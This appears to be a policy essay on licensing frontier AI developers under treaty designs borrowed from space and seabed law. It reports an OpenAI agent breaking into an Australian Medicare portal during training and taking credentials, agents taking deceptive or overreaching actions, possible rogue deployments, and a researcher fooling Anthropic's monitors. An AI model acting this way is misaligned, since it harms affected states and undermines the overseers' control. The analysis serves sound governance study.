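Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No treaty requires states to license these companies or take responsibility for them. But space law may already apply to some AI companies, because satellite operators increasingly rely on software that makes its own decisions, such as when to dodge debris.

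### Software written for space

Stefan-Michael Wedenig, in McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, argues that writing AI for spacecraft is a "national activity" under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. Space lawyers mostly accept that work on the ground can count as a national activity if its main purpose lies in space. Wedenig adds that only the country where the developer works can supervise it. That country would therefore have to license the developer and be responsible for the software, even if a company elsewhere operated the satellite. Wedenig and Nelson (2024), in the same work, suggest that states may not have noticed this responsibility.

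A working group disagreed about which state would be responsible for a satellite that uses AI, according to the International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024). In the group's example, one state operates the satellite with AI from a company in a second state, a cloud server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. One member thought the developer's state could be responsible, while others preferred the state that deploys and controls the satellite. The group's report also sets out a more basic objection, that AI is a component like a solar panel or a camera, and making components is not a space activity.

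The objection is persuasive for software that a developer sells and never updates. It is weaker if the developer keeps updating the software, because an update can change how a satellite behaves in flight. Still, the operator decides whether to install the software and what to use it for, so the operator's state seems the better first choice.

Even if Wedenig is right, his argument would affect few frontier AI developers. He deals only with narrow AI, built for one kind of problem, and with software meant for space. Developing a general-purpose model does not become a space activity just because a satellite company uses the model to write code. If the developer adapted a version to steer spacecraft, the adaptation might count as one, but the original training probably would not. States that wanted to license the training of general-purpose models would need a new treaty.

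### What earlier proposals borrowed

In *Lessons from history* (2020), Verity Harding, then a researcher at DeepMind and a fellow at Cambridge, recommended the Outer Space Treaty as an example for AI. She admired how rival powers had agreed on a short text early, before they could foresee every problem. She did not borrow Article VI, and wrote that the abilities of companies such as SpaceX "are not accounted for", although the article expressly covers non-governmental entities. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that fixed rules would go out of date, so governments would also need a body that could adjust them.

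Two proposals from 2023 came closer to licensing. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Chicago paper, suggested that each country ban the training or release of certain models without a licence. A national scientific authority would judge the danger and a management authority would decide on the licence, as under the convention on trade in endangered species. An international board could publicly name a country that was becoming a centre for dangerous training, a power Llerena borrowed from the drug treaties. Llerena also called for sanctions on states that fail to control private developers. That duty of control resembles a sponsoring state's duty under UNCLOS, but the paper's tables of comparable treaties include neither UNCLOS nor the Outer Space Treaty.

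*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organization that would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would license developers, and the organization would audit the regulators. Certified countries could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and to sell those countries advanced chips. The proposal is based on arrangements in aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. American aviation officials, for example, can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its government does not meet international safety standards.

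The AI summits that governments began holding in November 2023 produced declarations and voluntary commitments, but nobody set up a certifying organization. Later treaty drafts concentrated on stopping the most dangerous development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already combined a ban on development above one level of computing power with a duty to regulate development above a lower level.

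*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a much more detailed draft. The draft would ban the largest training runs and require approval for medium-sized ones, including those of private companies. Its precedents are mainly arms control treaties, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also compares it to nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

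*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses an agreement that states could leave in extraordinary circumstances. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has a similar clause, while parties to the Outer Space Treaty and UNCLOS can leave on a year's notice without giving a reason.

Space and seabed law have therefore had little influence on these drafts, although several propose something similar. The rest of the model has to be inferred from the two regimes themselves.

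### Which activities would need a licence?

A treaty could require a licence before a company trains a large model, before its staff use the model, and before it releases the model to others. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a thief could copy them. Internal use can cause harm before any customer sees the model, for example if it damages the company's own systems or escapes from them. Release exposes people outside the company to the model, and if the company publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

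Regulators know least about a model before it is trained. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits according to what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance, so they use the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. A training licence could therefore cover only what officials can check beforehand, such as the size of the run, the security of the data centre and the schedule of tests. Licences for internal use and release could then depend on the test results. The ISA separates exploration from mining for a similar reason.

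Existing thresholds are far apart.

| Rule | Training computation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, lower threshold | 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft, upper threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk" and extra duties |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ FLOP | Disclosure duties |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the choice of threshold matters. MIRI's draft would have banned its training run, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the run falls below the European and American thresholds. A licensing treaty could set a low threshold without creating too much paperwork for regulators if smaller runs needed only a general permission with standard conditions.

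A company would also need the licence before it starts a training run, because it could reach California's threshold in about a month with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of capacity.

### Which state would be responsible?

A developer could be incorporated in Singapore, have its executives and researchers in London, and rent a data centre in Norway. Singapore would have power over the company as a legal entity, but few of its people may be there. Norway could inspect the chips or cut their power, but its officials may not know what the company plans to do with the model. Britain could question the people who make the decisions.

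If the treaty copied the phrase "the appropriate State Party", each of the three governments could claim the job of supervising the company or leave it to the others. The treaty should therefore specify which state is responsible, and the best choice is probably the one from which the company controls training and release, which here is Britain. Norway would have a narrower duty to make sure that no large training run started in its data centres without a licence. India had no equivalent duty to check for a licence when it launched Swarm's satellites.

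Under a two-sponsor rule like the one in seabed law, Singapore and Britain would both be responsible. This would make it harder for a company to escape supervision by incorporating somewhere convenient, provided the treaty defined control better than UNCLOS does.

### What would supervisors check, and what would states register?

MIRI's draft gives the fullest description of supervision during training. A government would report each medium-sized training run in advance and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the computation. The run could begin only after one American and one Chinese inspector had approved it in writing at the data centre. An international technical body could then examine intermediate versions of the model and order a pause if it found worrying abilities or behaviour.

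National regulators could do most of this without foreign inspectors. They would also need to check the company's security, receive prompt reports of accidents, and test models already in use, since developers keep changing them. Supervision would have to last as long as the company kept the model's weights. Once the company published them, an order to it would not affect other people's copies, so the regulator would have to settle any doubts before release.

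A register of models could list the developer, the responsible state, the place and amount of training, the licence date and an emergency contact. Most of this could be public, with security details kept confidential. A separate register of chips would help inspectors find undeclared training runs. Trager and colleagues suggest giving each specialized chip a unique number. MIRI's draft would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to submit their registers and would update them at least every 90 days, whereas the space register has no fixed deadline.

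The states also need oversight. Trager and colleagues propose a certifying organization that would examine both whether a regulator had rules and whether it could reliably enforce them. Such an audit would catch a gap like Nauru's between statute and enforcement.

### Two treaty designs

Governments could combine these pieces in a treaty with national licensing only, as in space law, or add an international contract, as in seabed law.

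| | Space-style treaty | Seabed-style treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | National licence | National sponsorship and a contract with an international authority |
| Responsible state | State from which the company controls the model | That state and the state of incorporation |
| What the state answers for | The company's breaches, as if they were its own | Its own failure to supervise |
| Inspectors | National | National and international |
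| Register | Each state reports the models it licenses | The authority keeps the register |
| Check on states | Other parties, at regular meetings | The authority and a tribunal |
| Company's remedy | National courts | A tribunal that can review the authority's procedure |

The main clause of the space-style treaty could read, "Each party shall license and continuously supervise frontier AI developers controlled from its territory, and their breaches of this treaty are breaches by that party." The last part would avoid the dispute between Cheng and Schmeichel over whether a state that supervised a company carefully is still responsible for the company's breach. The treaty would also need to set rules for developers, such as a minimum standard of security for model weights or a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons.

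This version would need few new international institutions, and developers would reveal their secrets only to their own government. Trager and colleagues favour national regulators partly because a country with leading developers may fear that foreign inspectors would pass on what they learned. But other countries would have to trust the licensing state's account of what it found.

Under the seabed-style treaty, a developer would first obtain a certificate from its sponsors, then sign a contract that let the authority demand information, inspect data centres and suspend work. Unlike the ISA, an AI authority would have no exclusive sites to offer, but it could offer market access if the parties agreed to ban sales of models not under contract. MIRI's draft would go further than either design, because the United States and China could each veto a training run that the developer's own government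 wanted to allow.

The two designs would give different results if a developer lied. Say that a British company hides a failed safety test from inspectors who did everything reasonable, and gets permission to release its model. Criminals then use the model to shut down Chile's ports. Under the space-style treaty, the company's breach would count as Britain's, so Chile could claim from Britain. Under the seabed-style treaty, Chile could claim only from the company, and might have to bear any losses the company could not pay for. The drafters could reduce that shortfall with compulsory insurance or a compensation fund.

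### What existing laws already do

By late 2026, several governments had laws that could provide part of the national link in either design. Most of these laws require disclosure and some supervision, but don't require developers to get permission.

| Law | Permission before training? | Permission before release? | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No | Notification, testing, incident reports; the Commission can demand withdrawal |
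| California's SB 53 | No | No | Published safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Similar to California's, from January 2027 |
| China's generative AI rules | No | In practice yes, for services to the Chinese public | Security assessment, filing and content rules |
| Council of Europe convention | No | No | States choose how to address private companies' risks |

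EU law provides the strongest supervision of any Western law. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will, but it does not need the Commission's approval to continue. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The duties apply to models on the European market wherever the developer is based, as the EU Space Act's would to satellite services. They mostly do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

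California's law, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also publish a safety framework and can face penalties of up to $1 million if they do not follow it. This makes a company's own promises enforceable, much as DISH's disposal plan was, although California does not have to approve them.

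New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's, except that developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

China comes closest to authorization. Before offering a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public, a company generally has to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, which can delay the launch. The assessment mainly covers banned content, including political content, and the rules exempt research and models not offered to the public there. Regulators could use this procedure to license the release of frontier models, but they would need different tests and new powers over training.

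Congress was still considering federal rules in September 2026, when Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. One draft, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). These developers would be supervised but would not need a licence. The draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, which could remove California's and New York's rules before the federal audits had been shown to work. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about advanced AI.

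Senate negotiators went further in a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would come closer to authorization than anything in American law. It would still fall short of a licence if a company could release its model whenever the government failed to object in time.

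The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes it as the first binding international AI treaty. The convention obliges states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or others use AI. It applies fully to public authorities, but for private companies each state can choose between the convention's obligations and "other appropriate measures". It also exempts national security and most research. A state could therefore comply without licensing any frontier AI developer or answering for a developer's conduct.

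## Does the model fit frontier AI developers?

Licensing in space and on the seabed depends on conditions that neither treaty mentions. The companies are few and easy to identify, and outsiders can observe at least part of what they do. Regulators know roughly what can go wrong, and investigators can usually trace damage to its source. Some states have been willing to take responsibility for the companies, which could not easily escape those states' control. Each condition has failed at times, as Swarm's launch and TMC's American application show. An incident in June 2026 helps test how far these conditions hold for frontier AI developers.

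### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release. The model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself with software tools. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, relays the company's account of what followed. The agent had trouble finding the figures and discovered a way into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

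Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that documents released in Australia's parliament date the breach to the early morning of 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, so it took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

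In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable", though he said its direct effects were minor.

### What would the United States owe Australia?

Under present law, the United States probably owes Australia nothing. OpenAI is a private company, and there is no public evidence that American officials directed the task or adopted the result. Australia would have to show that the United States had failed in a duty of its own. The closest such duty is the one the International Court of Justice applied in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, when it held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. The Court said that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to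 be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Australia would therefore need evidence that American officials knew of the danger and could have acted. OpenAI itself seems not to have known about the breach until August, long after it ended.

Governments also disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts listed a version of it among voluntary norms. If Australian police opened a criminal case, Australia could still ask for help with evidence under the two countries' mutual assistance treaty.

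Suppose instead that both countries had joined an AI treaty with a clause like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, on Cheng's strict reading. OpenAI's conduct would then count as the conduct of the United States, and Australia would not have to prove anything about American officials. Australia could take most of the facts from OpenAI's public statement. The United States could hardly avoid responsibility by arguing that OpenAI never authorized the agent's actions. A state is responsible for its own officials even when they exceed their instructions, and it would be odd to treat a company's software more leniently.

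Australia would still have to identify a rule that the agent's conduct had broken. States do not agree that entering another government's computers always violates its sovereignty, and international law has no clear ban on peacetime spying. Australia's argument is stronger because the agent ran commands and wrote files instead of only reading them, but Australia could still lose. An AI treaty would need its own rule. If it required each party to keep its developers' systems out of other states' computers, for example, Australia would win easily.

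Under the 2011 due diligence standard, the case would depend on what American officials did before the breach. Australia would ask what rules applied to agents that train with access to the live internet, whether anyone checked compliance, and what warnings officials had received. Most of the answers would help Australia. No federal law required OpenAI to obtain a licence or admit inspectors. The risk was also already public knowledge. In May, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions (*Progress Report*, 2026). OpenAI added network restrictions and monitoring after the breach, which suggests that better precautions had been available.

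The United States would have a weak defence if it pointed to its hacking laws or to California's regulation of frontier developers. American hacking law punishes intentional access, which is hard to prove against a company that did not intend what its software did. California's law requires incident reports mainly for deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so this breach probably did not qualify. A better defence is that the breach was of a new kind, since The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

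| Rule | What Australia would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | American officials directed the agent, or knew of the danger and failed to act | No responsibility |
| Strict Article VI rule | What the agent did, and a rule against it | Responsible, if the treaty contains such a rule |
| 2011 due diligence standard | Inadequate American laws or supervision; for compensation, also that these caused the breach | Probably in breach, but compensation is doubtful |

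Compensation is doubtful because Australia would have to prove that proper supervision would have prevented the breach. An inspector who asked whether the model could reach the live internet might have prevented it, but that is hard to prove afterwards. Australia's own delays would also weaken a claim for the cost of late notice. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

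### Are there few enough developers?

METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered the internal models of four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Adding xAI and the leading Chinese developers might bring the number of frontier developers to about a dozen, fewer than the ISA's 21 contractors. These developers all need very large data centres, so regulators would have little trouble finding them.

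The number will stay small only for the newest abilities. Training methods keep improving, so a later developer can match an older model with much less computation. If the computation needed falls by two thirds a year, roughly the rate that the research group Epoch AI measured for language models up to 2023, a training run that now takes a month on 100,000 H100 chips could be done in a month on about 3,700 chips three years from now, and on about 410 five years from now. At 2025 prices, 410 chips would cost around $13 million, which thousands of organizations could afford.

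Supporters of licensing can answer that the first few developers matter most, because they discover what a new ability can do while everyone else still has time to prepare. This is a good reason to license them, but the benefit would be a delay of a few years, which governments would have to use to strengthen their defences.

### What can an outside supervisor see?

Anyone with radar can track a satellite, but a supervisor of an AI developer has to work inside the company. A data centre's electricity use shows that a company is running many chips, but not what the chips are doing. Even OpenAI needed weeks to learn what its own agent had done.

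Anthropic has tried a voluntary version of such supervision. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and they took no payment. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025.

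Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable because publishing a faster way to build AI would add to the risk METR was studying.

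The redactions limited what the public learned more than what METR learned. A government inspector could read the same material, keep it confidential and demand anything that was missing. METR could only make requests, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline them. The United States could give its officials this access by statute. In the meantime, Congress could use a subpoena, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) urges.

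Other governments would get no such access under a space-style treaty. A seabed-style treaty could provide it, but the details Anthropic redacted are the ones the company would least want foreign inspectors to see.

A public report can also be more reassuring than the company's internal view. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

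Supervisors would also need to examine models that never go on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources who spoke to the news site Axios, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, but Anthropic told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A licence tied to release would not cover such models, and it would not have covered the one that entered the Medicare portal.

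METR has concluded that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing a single model at release. Periodic assessment would be closer to the ISA's annual reports than to a launch licence, and it would let supervisors test a company's safeguards directly. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. A regulator would probably not learn about such a weakness from a company's own report.

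### Could a regulator judge the risk?

The FAA limits expected public casualties to one per 10,000 launches, and engineers can estimate that figure from a rocket's flight path and failure rate. AI regulators have no comparable, settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

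A regulator can still judge the risks over short periods. METR concluded that in early 2026 AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. A regulator could base a decision on findings like these, but would have to keep updating them, because METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

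A regulator that cannot measure a model's risk must decide who has the burden of proof. A developer that had to prove its model was safe might never get a licence, while officials who had to prove it was dangerous could hardly ever refuse one. The US Commerce Department put the burden on officials for its space certificates, but the worst outcomes there are much less severe. Officials could avoid part of the problem by requiring precautions that make sense at almost any level of risk, such as blocking internet access during training, keeping complete logs and reporting incidents promptly. These precautions would have prevented the Medicare breach or revealed it sooner, but they might not be enough for a model that can deceive its testers.

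Supervision may need fewer staff than expected, but they could be hard to recruit, because the few people with the right skills can earn far more at the companies. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks for one question at one company. At that rate, asking the same question about ten companies four times a year would take around 23 full-time people. Ten such questions would take about 230, which a rich government could afford. The Australian Computer Society has asked how the government will know that its testers are capable of the work, according to Information Age.

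### Can the rules keep up?

A threshold written into a treaty could easily be out of date before the treaty came into force. Negotiations on UNCLOS began in 1973, and the convention came into force in 1994. METR's estimate implies that in a single year Anthropic made about as much progress as two years would have brought at the earlier pace.

This objection mainly concerns treaties that contain technical detail. Article VI is 129 words long and has outlasted several generations of rockets because it leaves the detail to national law. Another solution is to make technical rules easier to amend, as the main convention on safety at sea does. Most of its technical amendments take effect automatically unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. An AI treaty could put its thresholds and tests in an annex with a similar procedure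 and a much shorter deadline for objections. But a quick procedure helps only if governments agree on what to change, and the ISA's members have struggled to agree for over a decade.

### Can anyone trace the harm?

OpenAI could trace the Medicare breach because the model ran on the company's own systems and left records. A licence could require developers to keep such records. Tracing may be easier for models that a company keeps on its own servers than it is in orbit, where a fragment too small to track can disable a satellite and leave no sign of whose it was.

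But Australia depended heavily on OpenAI's honesty. Services Australia learned of the breach from the company, nearly twelve weeks late. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement said the model had retrieved some. A company that found a more embarrassing breach might be tempted to keep quiet. Australia's official review therefore recommended considering "mandatory, time-bound" reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

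Tracing is much harder once a developer publishes a model's weights. Nobody can recall the copies, and anyone can alter them and run them on private computers, so investigators may never learn which model a criminal used.

If a launching state's lasting liability applied to published model weights, a state that licensed their release would stay liable indefinitely for what strangers anywhere in the world did with them. Most governments would forbid release or refuse to join the treaty. It would be fairer to hold the state responsible only for its decision to allow release, including whether officials tested the model properly beforehand. But the victim of a later misuse might then get no compensation from a state that had been careful.

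### Why would a state accept responsibility?

In space and on the seabed, states that accepted responsibility got something for their companies in return, either the freedom to operate or an exclusive claim. AI developers need nothing comparable from other countries. They train models on national territory, where a government already has full power to regulate them and can let them work without consulting anyone. A government with leading developers would therefore gain little by accepting new duties towards foreigners under an AI treaty.

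Under this model, a government would gain protection from other countries' developers. If a Chinese company's AI agent entered an American health database, the United States would want Chinese officials to explain the incident and prevent another. This reciprocal interest is probably weaker for a government that expects its own companies to cause more incidents abroad than foreign companies cause at home.

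If states were fully responsible for the worst accidents, the compensation owed could also exceed what any state could pay. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the world economy $12.5 trillion through 2024, more than twice what the US federal government collects in a year. If a model helped someone start a pandemic of that size, the liability gap would be far larger than any a seabed mine could cause, and neither insurance nor a compensation fund could cover it.

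Liability is also a poor deterrent at that scale, because a state that can't pay $12 trillion has no more to fear from a bill for $50 trillion. States could still accept capped liability for ordinary accidents, as they have for nuclear power and oil spills. For catastrophes, a treaty would have to rely on prevention, including the power to stop a training run.

### Could developers move?

Frontier developers are less mobile than shipowners. A shipowner can change a ship's flag with some paperwork, but a developer needs tens of thousands of chips, a large supply of electricity and specialized staff. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build. A developer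 that left California to avoid a licence would still need American permission to export its best chips to many countries.

An AI developer could move part of its work out of a licensing state without moving its headquarters. It can rent computing power abroad, and once it has trained a model, it can transfer the weights quickly. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A licensing state would therefore have to regulate transfers of weights as well as training, and the country receiving the weights would need rules on their use.

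Host countries have some influence because developers keep looking for new sites and power supplies. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the approval of new data centres in Australia came under closer scrutiny after the Medicare breach. But a host that demands too much may lose the investment to a neighbour. Countries that want data centres could easily face the kind of competition that Nauru faces for one mining company.

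### What if the United States stays outside?

American absence from UNCLOS mattered little while nobody could mine the seabed at a profit, but American absence from an AI treaty would matter from the start, because the treaty would not bind the home state of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. American officials might also hesitate to join without China, since Chinese developers would then be free to run training that American companies could not. For now the United States relies partly on promises by the companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) refers to a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge gives other countries, such as Australia, no rights.

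Treaty members could make access to their markets depend on compliance, much as port states inspect foreign ships. Applying this condition to the company, rather than to each product, could also cover models the company never sells. A possible example is Australia's planned regulator, which would be able to penalize AI companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't rapidly report cybersecurity incidents. If the law covered every developer that does business in Australia, OpenAI would have to report a breach by an unreleased model to keep selling ChatGPT there.

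A developer might leave the Australian market, with its 28 million people, rather than let foreign inspectors see its most valuable research. It would be more reluctant to leave the EU market, with 450 million. Treaty members can therefore use market access to obtain incident reports and some testing from companies based in a state outside the treaty, but probably not a right to stop their training, which only the home state could realistically enforce.

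### The case for adopting it anyway

Supporters of the model still have a strong argument even if most of these objections are right. Many of the failures in space and seabed law come from distance, but frontier developers work in offices and data centres under the jurisdiction of governments with courts, police and technical agencies. Supervision has been the weakest part of the model in space and seabed law, but it should be easier for AI if governments choose to pay for it. With a tiny staff and no legal powers, METR learned a good deal in eleven weeks.

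They can also point to what happens without a treaty. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. He had to complain to the company because no government was obliged to answer to him.

Even a modest treaty could change that. It could require each party to license frontier developers, including their internal work, and to report any intrusion into another state's systems within 72 hours of its discovery. Under such terms, Australia would have heard about the breach by about 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did, and from a government it could question. The parties would not need to agree first on who pays for a pandemic or whether anyone may publish weights. They could add stricter duties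 later, as regulators did with space debris.

This argument works best for incidents that a competent inspector could prevent or notice. For the most dangerous models, a licence might make people feel safer than they are. A company could cite official approval in its defence even if the officials had no reliable way to test for what went wrong. Regulators could reduce these risks by publishing, with every licence, what they had checked and what they could not.
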